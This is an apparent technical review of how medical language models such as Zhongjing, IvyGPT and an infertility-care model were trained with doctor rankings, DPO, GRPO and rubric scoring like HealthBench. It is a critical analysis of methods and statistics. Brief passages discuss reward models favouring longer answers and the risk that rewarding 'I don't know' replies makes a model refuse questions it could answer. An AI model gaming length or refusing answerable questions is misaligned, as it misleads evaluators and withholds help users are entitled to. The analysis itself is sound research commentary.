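Yang and colleagues group the first three under safety, the next three under professionalism and the last three under fluency. If two criteria conflict, the higher one takes priority, so an accurate but cold answer ranks above a kind one with the wrong drug. This improves on the prompt for HuatuoGPT's judge, which set no order of priority.

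The annotators worked independently, and when two of them ranked the answers differently, a third medical expert decided. This may have happened often, because four answers can be put in 24 orders. Two annotators who agreed on pairs of answers as often as InstructGPT's labelers did would probably produce identical orders for only a minority of requests. If so, the expert's preferences could have shaped much of the data. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed. The training data also contains only the final order, so a ranking the expert had to settle counts as much as one the annotators agreed on.

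Zhongjing's ranking data consisted of 20,000 items. Half were sampled at random from the fine-tuning data, and half came from outside it to prepare the model for unfamiliar requests.

### From four answers to a reward

Each ranking covered four answers. In one illustration, a patient asks how to treat shingles, a viral disease. One answer recommends antiviral drugs and another recommends antibiotics, which do not work against viruses. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, because each answer is preferred to every answer ranked below it. The ranking's loss is the average of the pairwise losses for these six pairs.

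It is unclear how many pairs this produced, because Yang and colleagues report 20,000 "ranked sentences", which could mean requests or answers. If they were requests, there were 120,000 pairs, and with two annotators per request, each of the six would have made nearly 6,700 rankings. If they were answers, there were 5,000 requests and 30,000 pairs.

The pairs do not record why one answer ranked above another, so they weaken the priority order that the annotators followed. When two answers are equally accurate and safe, a lower criterion decides between them, and if most pairs are like that, most of the training signal concerns clarity, initiative or tone. The reward model combines all the criteria into a single score, and a medical error is not guaranteed to lower that score more than several small improvements in clarity, initiative or tone raise it.

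Yang and colleagues made the unusual choice to start Zhongjing's reward model from the medical base, which had trained on medical text but had not yet gone through medical SFT. HuatuoGPT's developers had built theirs from the fine-tuned chat model. Yang and colleagues reasoned that their own fine-tuned model had learned "excessive chat abilities" that could interfere with judging. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test it by also training a reward model from the fine-tuned version. The medical base had also already had some chat training, since it was built from Ziya-LLaMA, a chat model.

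When all four answers to a question contained errors, Yang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers by hand with replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't know". The accuracy criterion requires the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, so the replacements gave the reward model examples of good responses to such questions.

This only helps if the model can identify those questions. A reward model that scores apologies highly regardless of the question would encourage the model to refuse questions it could answer well. Checking for this would require counting how often Zhongjing admitted ignorance on questions it would otherwise get right and on ones it would get wrong. The developers report neither figure, nor the number of answers they replaced.

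### IvyGPT: scores in place of rankings

Another Chinese model from the summer of 2023 used human feedback, but its paper gives far less detail about the people who provided it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *IvyGPT*, fine-tuned the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 307,000 questions and answers from HuatuoGPT's released data and public websites. They then sampled several answers to each request. The paper says that people scored these answers for informativeness, coherence, factual accuracy against a real doctor's diagnosis, and fit with human preferences, but its next sentence attributes the scores to a "scoring LLM". It does not resolve this contradiction or give the number of raters or their qualifications.

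IvyGPT made the opposite choice to Zhongjing and started its reward model from the fine-tuned chat model, citing better generalisation. Both groups gave plausible reasons, but neither tested the two starting points against each other.

The evaluation also provides little evidence that the human scoring made IvyGPT's answers better. On 100 questions, a program turned each answer into a list of 64 numbers based on its words and measured how similar this was to the list for a human answer. IvyGPT scored 93.58 and ChatGPT 89.13. Answers score higher on this measure if they use the same vocabulary as a doctor, but advice to take a drug can get nearly the same score as advice not to take it.

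### How Zhongjing did against other models

Yang and colleagues tested Zhongjing much more thoroughly. For conversations, they set aside 1,000 dialogues from CMtMedQA and included 200 hostile, ethically difficult or leading questions. For single questions, they used the 6,000-question test portion of Huatuo-26M, a separate Chinese dataset. Medical experts judged safety, and GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency together.

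The division of labour makes sense, because spotting a missed drug interaction takes more expertise than spotting an awkward sentence, but it was less strict in practice. Yang and colleagues explain in their appendix that GPT-4 also judged safety, and that the experts could consult its verdicts to save time. Experts who have seen a verdict are more likely to agree with it, so the safety results are not purely human judgements.

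The table gives Zhongjing's wins and losses as percentages of all comparisons. The rest were ties.

| Zhongjing against | Safety, conversations | Professionalism and fluency, conversations | Safety, single questions | Professionalism and fluency, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 to 39 | 49 to 27 | 26 to 46 | 40 to 33 |
| HuatuoGPT | 68 to 19 | 52 to 22 | 65 to 23 | 51 to 29 |
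| Ziya-LLaMA | 54 to 30 | 71 to 19 | 44 to 38 | 56 to 31 |
| DoctorGLM | 83 to 10 | 80 to 8 | 81 to 11 | 78 to 13 |

Zhongjing also beat BenTsao in at least 94% of comparisons on every measure.

The most sobering result is that ChatGPT did better than Zhongjing on safety, even though it had no special medical training and Zhongjing's developers had put safety at the top of their ranking rules. The paper does not say how many questions or conversations the experts judged. The gap on single questions would be unlikely to be chance even if they judged only 100. The smaller gap in conversations could be chance if they judged 100, but not if they judged all 1,000. Yang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's advantage to its size and write that Zhongjing has only 1% as many parameters, but by their own figures of 13 billion and 175 billion, it has about 7%.

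Zhongjing's win over HuatuoGPT does not show that doctors' rankings are better than ChatGPT's, because the HuatuoGPT tested had 7 billion parameters and a different base model. On safety, Zhongjing beat HuatuoGPT by a wider margin than it beat its own unmodified base model, Ziya-LLaMA. Ziya was apparently already fairly safe, so part of Zhongjing's lead over HuatuoGPT may come from its base model.

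Zhongjing's lead over Ziya is the best measure of what the medical training added, and it was larger on the developers' own data. Zhongjing won 71% of comparisons for professionalism and fluency on dialogues from CMtMedQA and 56% on questions from Huatuo-26M. For safety, its share of wins fell from 54% to 44%. The two tests differ in length and format, which could explain some of the drop, but one would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from learning the style of one dataset.

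### What RLHF changed

The ablations compared the full model with versions trained without one of the stages, using only questions from the CMtMedQA test. The figures are the share of comparisons that the full model won or, for length, the share in which its answer was longer.

| Stage removed from the competitor | Safety | Professionalism | Fluency | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 81% | 56% | 69% | 91% |
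| Further pretraining | 54% | 87% | 69% | 66% |

The two stages seem to have had different effects. Training on medical text mainly improved professionalism, as one would expect if it supplied knowledge, while RLHF mainly improved safety and made the answers longer. Zhongjing's developers intended RLHF to reduce untruthful, harmful and unfriendly replies. The safety result gives stronger evidence than HuatuoGPT's ablation that a preference stage helps.

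Yang and colleagues credit the CMtMedQA dataset for Zhongjing's skill in conversation, but they had no version of the model trained without it. They also did not count how often the model asked a question, with or without RLHF. Initiative is one of the nine criteria, so the rankings should have encouraged questions, but the published results do not show whether they did.

### Are longer answers better?

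Yang and colleagues treat an answer's length as a simple measure of how much information it contains. Wang and colleagues do the same for IvyGPT, whose answers averaged 271 words and also grew longer with reinforcement learning.

This view has some merit. A doctor's typed reply of one or two lines often leaves out how to take a medicine, what to avoid and which symptoms require a hospital visit. Adding this information makes an answer longer and safer. Further pretraining also made Zhongjing's answers longer in two of three comparisons, without any reward for length, perhaps because the model had more information to include.

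But the ranking rules favoured length. Under the ninth criterion, overly brief language is unacceptable, while the request for concise explanations is only part of the fifth. When none of the four answers had an obvious medical error, annotators may well have picked the fullest one. A reward model can easily learn to prefer longer answers, since length is much easier to detect than a wrong dose, and reinforcement learning then pushes every answer to be longer.

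The ablation cannot separate the two explanations. If both figures come from the same answers, the RLHF model's answer was both safer and longer in at least 72% of comparisons, which is almost all of those it won on safety. Comparing only answers of similar length, or giving both models the same word limit, would have shown how much of the safety gain remained. The gain is probably real, because it is large and experts helped judge it, but the greater length should not count as a second improvement.

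Zhao and colleagues give an example of a long answer winning undeservedly. Asked about milk for a small child, HuatuoGPT-II wrote a long reply in a doctor's tone that falsely claimed skimmed and low-fat milk usually contain more protein and calcium. Despite this error, the automatic comparison rated the reply higher than CareBot's. Zhao and colleagues chose the example to defend CareBot, their own model, but the error is plain.

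Zhongjing's sample consultation has a similar problem. A patient describes five months of red, peeling and painfully itchy skin on the hands and feet, which began after a COVID-19 vaccination, and lists three medicines. Zhongjing's first reply suggests an allergic reaction and asks about medicines and allergies, although the patient has just named the medicines. It also refers to an earlier cough and chest pain that the patient never mentioned, and links them to pneumonia. The next reply mentions shingles, which also has no basis in the conversation.

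Yang and colleagues print the full exchange in their appendix, but the excerpt at the front of the published paper replaces the cough and the shingles with ellipses. The main text also praises Zhongjing for identifying allergic dermatitis or a drug rash and for advising a change of allergy medicine, but it was HuatuoGPT that gave this answer to the same patient. One consultation cannot show how often Zhongjing invents symptoms, but its developers chose this one to demonstrate its strengths, after a training process that put accuracy first.

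### What other groups found

Zhao and colleagues later tested Zhongjing on CMtMedQA, the dataset on which it should have had the greatest advantage. It scored 2.05 out of 5, against 3.91 for HuatuoGPT and 4.29 for ChatGPT. On a second set of multi-turn cases, it scored 2.57, against 3.76 for HuatuoGPT. The researchers suggest that repeated changes in training data made the model forget much of what it knew, and that its fine-tuning data was too limited and of poor quality.

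Those scores are so low that something else may have gone wrong. Zhongjing got 2.26 for fluency, where HuatuoGPT got 4.94, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have preferred such broken text in 2023. On a set of American medical exam questions, Zhongjing answered 11.3% correctly, which is worse than guessing. A model usually falls that far below chance because it fails to give an answer in the expected form. The released model may have needed a prompt format or settings that Zhao and colleagues did not use. Even so, a model that doesn't work properly in another group's test setup is of limited use to anyone else.

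*PediatricsGPT* (2024), which presents a Chinese model for children's medicine, reports a more favorable result for Zhongjing. It compares several models on three sets of 300 questions, and Zhongjing did better than a 13-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT on 29 of 30 automatic scores. Most of these scores measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and the rest measure how varied its wording is. They show that Zhongjing could produce normal, relevant text on questions from outside its own dataset, but not that its advice was sound.

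### Doing without the doctors

Further pretraining followed by SFT and RLHF soon became an established recipe, and *ChiMed-GPT* (2024) used it for another Chinese medical model. CareBot's developers replaced the doctors' rankings with GPT-4's judgments. For each request, GPT-4 wrote an answer in the role of a doctor, then chose the better of that answer and CareBot's own. The developers trained CareBot on the resulting pairs with DPO. Its average score rose from 4.53 to 4.58 on CMtMedQA and from 4.22 to 4.31 on the second set of cases. Completeness improved most on both, which again may partly reflect longer answers.

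*PediatricsGPT* compares methods more directly. No one had to rank answers for its preference pairs, because the preferred answer was a restyled reply from the training data and the rejected one came from a weaker medical model. Three doctors compared several versions of the model with ChatGPT on five sets of questions. Adding RLHF raised the share of wins by 1 to 3 percentage points over a version with no preference training, and the developers' own variant of DPO raised it by 2 to 4. With at most 300 questions in each set, differences this small could easily be chance, but they don't suggest that the simpler DPO variant was worse.

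## The infertility study: methods compared on the same patient records

HuatuoGPT, Zhongjing and similar models differ in base model, data and preference method, so it is hard to credit a result to any one of these. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more controlled by fine-tuning one medical model on records from a Chinese hospital, then training copies of it further with DPO or GRPO. GRPO scored slightly higher in the automatic tests, but fertility doctors who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the model trained with SFT alone.

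### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO, introduced in 2023, replaces RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning with a single loss on the preference pairs. In *IIMedGPT*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) presented DPO's derivation and used the method to train a Chinese medical model.

It starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model writes answer y to request x with probability

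π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.3 and the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers. If one answer's reward is 0.6 higher, the best model writes it exp(0.6/0.3), or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But solving the equation for the reward gives

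r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given request. The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. Putting the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π* leaves the DPO loss:

L_DPO = − log σ(β · [Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected]), where Δ = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Each Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. In effect, this change serves as the answer's reward.

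Liu and colleagues set β to 0.3. Before training, both log-probability changes are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the preferred answer's log-probability then rises by 0.5 and the rejected one's falls by 1.5, the two changes differ by 2. Multiplying this difference by β gives 0.6, and the loss drops to about 0.44.

Now suppose both log-probabilities fall, the preferred answer's by 1 and the rejected answer's by 5. The difference is 4, multiplying it by β gives 1.2, and the loss is about 0.26. The loss has improved even though the model is now only 37% as likely to write the preferred answer as it was at the start.

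The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has judged. The risk is greater when the two answers are similar, because making one less likely tends to make similar text less likely too. DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs without having the model write new ones, so the loss does not measure what those other answers are like. To find out, developers have to track the preferred answer's probability separately and read what the model writes.

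### How GRPO compares a group of answers

GRPO has the model write new answers throughout training. For each request, the model writes a group of them, and a reward function scores each one. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, usually as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing answers with their group's average saves a lot of memory because it avoids the second network that PPO needs, which is typically about as large as the model itself. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

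The rest is close to PPO. For each token, training increases

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which is PPO's limit on each round of updates. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so when the final decision is right, training also makes the explanation before it more likely, whether or not the explanation made sense.

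### What the hospital records contained

Liu and colleagues used 8,201 patient records from a university hospital in Sichuan, dating from 2020 to 2022. The records combined measurements such as age, weight and hormone levels with notes on ultrasound findings and medical history. From these, the model had to work out five things:

- the type of infertility (primary if the patient has never conceived, secondary if she has)
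- the initial diagnosis
- the treatment, from 11 options
- the protocol for stimulating the ovaries, from 12 options
- the starting dose of gonadotropin, a hormone that makes eggs mature

About 71% of the patients had received a form of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilise the eggs in a dish. Another 18% had received a form of ICSI, in which a specialist injects a single sperm into each egg, and 11% had their embryos genetically tested.

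The records contained the doctors' decisions but not their reasons. Writing out the reasoning for thousands of patients would have cost too much, so a language model did it, guided by six example cases with explanations that two senior doctors had prepared. The training answers therefore pair real decisions with synthetic reasoning, which can be sensible and still differ from the doctor's actual reasons.

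The base model was OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. SFT used 80% of the records. The researchers then assembled 1,678 alignment samples, weighted towards cases that were difficult for the SFT model. Fifty came from two especially hard treatment categories and 628 from categories that the model often confused. The model had got the treatment, the protocol or both wrong in another 700, and had got both right in the remaining 300.

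For DPO, the preferred answer in each pair was based on the patient record and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own, with no doctor comparing the two. In 300 pairs, nearly a fifth of the total, the rejected answer had the correct treatment and protocol, so DPO trained the model away from answers that were right on both. The two answers in those pairs could differ in diagnosis or dose, or only in wording.

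The samples came from the SFT model's answers to both training and test records. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they removed those test records before comparing the methods. If they did not, DPO and GRPO had an unfair advantage over SFT.

### A reward for four decisions

GRPO used the same samples without the rejected answers. Its reward compared four of the model's decisions with the record:

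reward = 0.2 × infertility type + 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × protocol + 0.2 × dose

The first three parts each score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Doctors adjust the dose in steps of 25 units, so a dose within 25 units of the recorded one scores 1, and a dose that is off by 26 to 50 units scores 0.5.

Suppose a patient's record lists primary infertility, standard IVF, a particular protocol and a dose of 225 units. The model gets the infertility type and treatment right, but names a different protocol and suggests 275 units. Its reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.6. If three other answers to the same case score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, the average for the four answers is also 0.6. The first answer has an advantage of zero, and training makes the answer that scored 1.0 more likely and the two that scored 0.4 less likely.

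The different protocol lowers the model's reward by 0.3 even if it would have suited the patient just as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may reasonably choose different protocols for the same patient. The reward also has no term for the initial diagnosis or the reasoning.

### GRPO's small lead in the automatic test

The table shows how often each model's answers matched the record. A separate language model judged whether the diagnoses matched, because doctors word them in many ways.

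| Decision | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Protocol | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| All diagnoses correct | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

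The researchers also tried adding written guidelines to the SFT model's prompt, with no further training. This lowered the average to 75.01%.

GRPO's average score was 0.45 percentage points higher than SFT's. On the test set of about 820 records, GRPO chose the recorded treatment for about 22 more patients than SFT did and the recorded protocol for 11 fewer. Treatment was the only one of the four rewarded decisions that improved. The initial diagnosis also improved, although it earned no reward. Liu and colleagues ran no significance tests on these scores.

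They emphasise GRPO's progress on rare treatments, especially a form of embryo testing for single-gene disorders, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 20.9 points. The published percentages imply that GRPO got 10 of the 16 patients right, up from 7. By the same calculation, it got about 25 more standard IVF cases right and 9 fewer standard ICSI cases, so its gain on treatments came mostly from the most common one. Doctors often choose ICSI because the sperm are unlikely to fertilise an egg unaided, so a model biased towards standard IVF could lead some couples to waste a treatment cycle.

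None of the models learned much about choosing a protocol. The SFT model was right 63.7% of the time, but its F1 score averaged over the 12 protocols was only 7.75%. A model that named the same protocol for every patient and was right equally often would score about 6.5%.

DPO's result is harder to explain. The model kept most of its accuracy on the three classification tasks, but the share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis fell by more than half. The headline average leaves out diagnosis, so it does not reflect this drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the paired answers shared so much text that it obscured the important differences. The weakness in the DPO loss described above could also be responsible, since the rejected answers often resembled the preferred ones. Tracking the probability of the preferred answers would have helped settle this, but the paper reports no such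 figures.

### Why the doctors preferred the SFT model

In a blind evaluation, specialists in reproductive medicine reviewed 100 cases, each with an answer from the SFT model, one from the GRPO model and one based on the patient's original plan. They chose the SFT answer as the best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the original plan in 22.7%.

They also rated the two models' answers on a five-point scale. SFT scored higher than GRPO for reasoning (4.17 versus 4.08) and for the feasibility of the treatment plan (4.21 versus 4.09). Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. Liu and colleagues call the conflict between these ratings and the automatic scores an "alignment paradox", in which training that improves a model's measured accuracy can make doctors trust it less.

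The conflict is real but smaller than its name suggests. SFT's average lead was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences between paired ratings, with effect sizes of 0.22 for reasoning and 0.25 for feasibility. If those differences follow a bell curve, SFT would get the higher rating in about 60% of cases. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values were 0.048 and 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. SFT's lead looks much larger in the vote because even a slight preference counts as a full vote.

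GRPO's explanations also contained irrelevant or invented information less often, which matters for safety. The doctors found it in 15.0% of them, compared with 18.6% for SFT. This difference could well be chance in a sample of 100 cases, but it counts against the idea that GRPO made the answers worse in every respect.

A simple explanation for the other results is that GRPO did not reward clear reasoning, so only the KL penalty kept the explanations from getting worse. SFT, by contrast, trained the model to copy complete explanations in a style that senior doctors had helped to shape. Liu and colleagues explain the results in much the same way and recommend rewarding the reasoning as well. Until someone tests this on the same records, the study is evidence against rewarding only final decisions, and much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

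The doctors' low vote for the original plans also casts doubt on the automatic test. The test scored models against those plans, and GRPO's reward was based on them, but the doctors preferred a model's answer more than three quarters of the time. They were judging complete answers, so they may have disliked the explanation rather than the plan. But if they often thought another plan would suit the patient better, agreement with the record is a poor measure of quality, and a lead of 0.45 points on it means very little. Neither evaluation measured whether the patients conceived or had complications.

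### Where DPO helped

DPO did much better in a September 2025 study by Savage, Ma and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained two general models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on four kinds of clinical task, first with SFT and then with DPO.

The table gives the scores before training, after SFT and after DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 1.

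| Task | Training and test examples | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection (F1) | 300 and 200 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 and 410 | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note (1 to 5) | 4,500 and 300 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 and 200 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
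| Decide whether the message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 and 200 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

DPO made no significant difference to the infection task, where SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score. It improved on SFT in every other row except Mistral's judgement of urgency. It also took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

Savage and colleagues propose that SFT teaches a model to associate words with answers, while DPO gives it a deeper grasp of a task by also showing it wrong answers. They did not test this idea, and the triage results fit it poorly. Each message had only two possible labels in each task, so the correct label already implied that the other was wrong, and showing the rejected label added no information. Yet SFT hardly improved Llama 3's choice of who should reply, and DPO then raised the score sharply. Perhaps SFT had not extracted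 all it could from the examples, and different training settings might have closed some of the gap.

The summaries have a different problem, because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred ones and graded the results. Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones. DPO clearly moved the models towards summaries that GPT-4 rates highly, but no doctor checked whether these were more useful.

The exam questions provide the best evidence for DPO. The preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was a wrong option chosen at random. At least two doctors graded every response and agreed on 97.2% of them. DPO scored higher than SFT by 8 points with Llama 3 and 7 points with Mistral, and both gains were statistically significant. Both models still got most of the questions wrong.

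Each exam answer in these pairs was a diagnosis or a treatment, so the two answers differed almost only in medical content. The infertility answers contained long explanations and several decisions, and the two answers in a pair could differ in any of them. This difference between the studies probably matters. Savage and colleagues also tried several values of β and several learning rates for each task and kept the best, while the infertility study reports a single setting for DPO.

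### What a preference pair teaches

A pair labels one answer as better without giving the reason, so the model can learn any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers. What it learns therefore depends on how the developers choose the answers.

For IIMedGPT, doctors and medical postgraduates ranked answers by safety, then professionalism, then fluency, an order borrowed from Zhongjing. Their rankings produced 15,000 preferences, a third of them on requests from outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that DPO improved all three qualities and that IIMedGPT beat Zhongjing. But IIMedGPT had a newer base model, Qwen-14B, so the comparison is weak evidence about DPO.

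One of IIMedGPT's sample answers in the paper contains an error despite this training. A patient with diabetes and high blood pressure asks which blood pressure drug to take. IIMedGPT recommends an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two common classes of drug, but the Chinese text gives eplerenone as an example, which belongs to neither class. The paper's English translation replaces it with enalapril, which is an ACE inhibitor. Most of the other models compared gave only general advice, so IIMedGPT's answer looks more expert, and someone ranking answers quickly could easily prefer it.

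Software can rank a model's answers when doctors have little time to do it. In *Enhancing the Traditional Chinese Medicine Capabilities of Large Language Model*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had only 181 cases for training a model to diagnose patients and prescribe herbs. The fine-tuned model wrote three answers to each case, and the researchers ranked them using four methods. One method compared the wording of each answer with the practitioner's, and another compared the meaning. In the other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 each scored the answers using the practitioner's answer as a reference.

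A Borda count merged the rankings. With three answers, each ranking gives 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose both text comparisons rank answer A first, with B second in one and last in the other, while both language models rank B first and A second. A gets 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points and B gets 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 5, so A becomes the preferred answer even though both language models ranked B first.

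All four methods favoured answers close to what one practitioner had prescribed, so the pairs trained the models to match those prescriptions. The final test also measured overlap with the practitioner's text. On one such measure, GLM-4 scored 18.2 with two worked examples in the prompt, 52.5 after SFT, and 1.3 points more after DPO. The three other models gained between 1.0 and 3.9 points from DPO. Yu and colleagues write that the questions used for ranking came from the test set. That alone could explain gains of this size. No practitioner judged the models' prescriptions, and a prescription that shares most of its herbs with the reference can still contain one that the patient should not take.

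Some developers use a language model to write both the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) wanted kinder answers for people who care for relatives with dementia. They had a model write one answer that was cold, technical, about 200 tokens long and could include prescriptions, and another that was friendly, simple, about 100 tokens long and free of prescriptions. Training Llama 3.1 on 1,000 such pairs with DPO raised its empathy score, as rated by a language model, from 0.696 to 0.725.

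The gain is modest for such a stark contrast, and it is hard to interpret because the answers in each pair differed in four ways at once. A model could satisfy many of these pairs just by writing less. The DPO model's score for factual correctness also rose, from 0.730 to 0.782, although the instructions had asked for accuracy in both answers. Umucu and colleagues credit DPO with making the model more factual, but nothing in the pairs was designed to teach facts, and shorter, plainer answers may have been easier to match with the reference.

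Pairs built from exam questions avoid this confusion, but in one study training on them improved accuracy only slightly. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 0.1 billion parameters, to prefer the correct option to each of the wrong ones. DPO increased the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect options from 0.104 to 0.540, which means the correct option went from about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to about 1.7 times. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 37.0% to 38.4%.

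The two figures can diverge because accuracy changes only when the correct option overtakes all the others. On a question the model already gets right, DPO can keep widening the gap without changing the answer. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little knowledge. That seems right for a model this small, which scored 28.1% on four-option American licensing questions, where guessing would give 25%. Larger models have more knowledge to draw out, which may be why DPO helped Llama 3 and Mistral more.

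The closest parallel to the infertility study comes from models that answer questions about medical images. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) examined the common practice of training a model to prefer reference answers to its own. The reference answers were short, while the model's were long and explanatory. During DPO, the model learned this difference in style. It got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and its own answers shrank towards the reference length, but their medical accuracy did not improve.

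In one example, a model correctly answers that the angles between the ribs and the diaphragm are preserved on a chest X-ray, and explains what that means. After DPO, it answers only "No", which is wrong.

The researchers also examined which words training made more probable. They took three models, trained with DPO, an existing medical variant of DPO and their own method, and had each score the same correct X-ray reports. For each report, they recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical terms the most. It was the DPO model in 14% of reports, well below the 33% expected by chance, and the model trained with their own method in 59%. These percentages compare the methods and don't show what share of DPO's effect fell on medical terms. But the DPO model most often ranked first on the remaining words, which suggests that much of DPO's effect went into phrasing.

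To fix this, they edit the model's own answer. If it contains an error, they correct only the wrong words and mark the corrected version as preferred. If it is right, they introduce a plausible mistake and mark that version as rejected. The two versions might then differ only in whether an abnormality is in the left or the right lung.

The researchers compared ways of writing the answer pairs, using the same loss throughout. On the SLAKE test, accuracy was 56.6% with pairs of the reference answer and the model's own answer. Editing the model's answer raised it to 63.6%, and writing both answers in the short reference style gave 62.1%. On the VQA-RAD test, the reference style worked best, with 61.2% against 58.1% for edited answers and 57.4% for the original pairs. Matching the style of the two answers helped on both tests, but the best style depended on the test.

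These results make it plausible that DPO collapsed in the infertility study for a similar reason, since the pairs there also preferred the reference to the model's own answer. The gap in style was probably narrower, because the model that produced the rejected answers had already been trained to write like the references over ten passes through the training records. But in the 300 pairs where the model's answer already had the right treatment and protocol, the remaining differences may have been mostly in wording.

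## HealthBench and ClinAlign: doctors' judgements written as scoring criteria

A rubric records the reasons for a doctor's judgement, which preference pairs leave out. Doctors list the points that a good answer to a particular request should contain and the mistakes it should avoid, and give each a weight. A language model then checks answers against the list, and the weighted total serves as a test score or a training reward.

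Preferring one answer to another also doesn't establish that the better answer is good enough. In *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 18,685 blind comparisons between the answers of 13 medical models. They also rated answers on a scale where a negative score meant the answer was unsafe, misleading or inadequate. Models that the clinicians often preferred could still do badly on safety.

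Rubrics suit open-ended medical questions because these have no single correct answer. Two good replies to a worried parent may use entirely different wording, but both should name the symptoms that need a doctor's attention. A rubric gives partial credit for an incomplete reply, and developers can see which criteria the reply failed.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in May 2025. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test.

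Most criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34, called "consensus criteria", apply to many and cover general behaviour, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring rule. They work for Synduct, a company that used HealthBench to test its own clinical assistant. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and

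score = points of all the criteria that the answer meets / sum of the positive points

Suppose a patient on a blood thinner falls, hits their head and develops a worsening headache. The table shows an invented rubric and three possible answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now | +7 | met | met | – |
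| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding in the brain more likely | +5 | – | – | met |
| Advises having someone stay with the patient | +3 | met | – | met |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the pain | −6 | met | – | – |
| Score | | 4/15 = 27% | 7/15 = 47% | 8/15 = 53% |

Answer A loses 6 points for recommending a drug that makes bleeding worse. Answer C scores highest, although it doesn't recommend that the patient go to hospital, because the two less important criteria it meets are together worth more than the most important one.

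Doctors can guard against this by giving the crucial point more weight. In a case that Ravichandran and colleagues present, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician in its first sentence or two to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. Synduct's assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids but lost 10 because it did not mention calling for help. It also missed 8 points for a specific drug dose. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%.

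HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. A 2025 chart from OpenAI shows GPT-4o scoring 0.0% on it, o3 31.6% and GPT-5 46.2%. GPT-4o's actual average may have been negative, because OpenAI's scoring code turns a negative average into zero. The same three models scored between 88.7% and 95.7% on the consensus criteria, so those criteria alone showed little difference between them.

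### Do the judge and the doctors agree?

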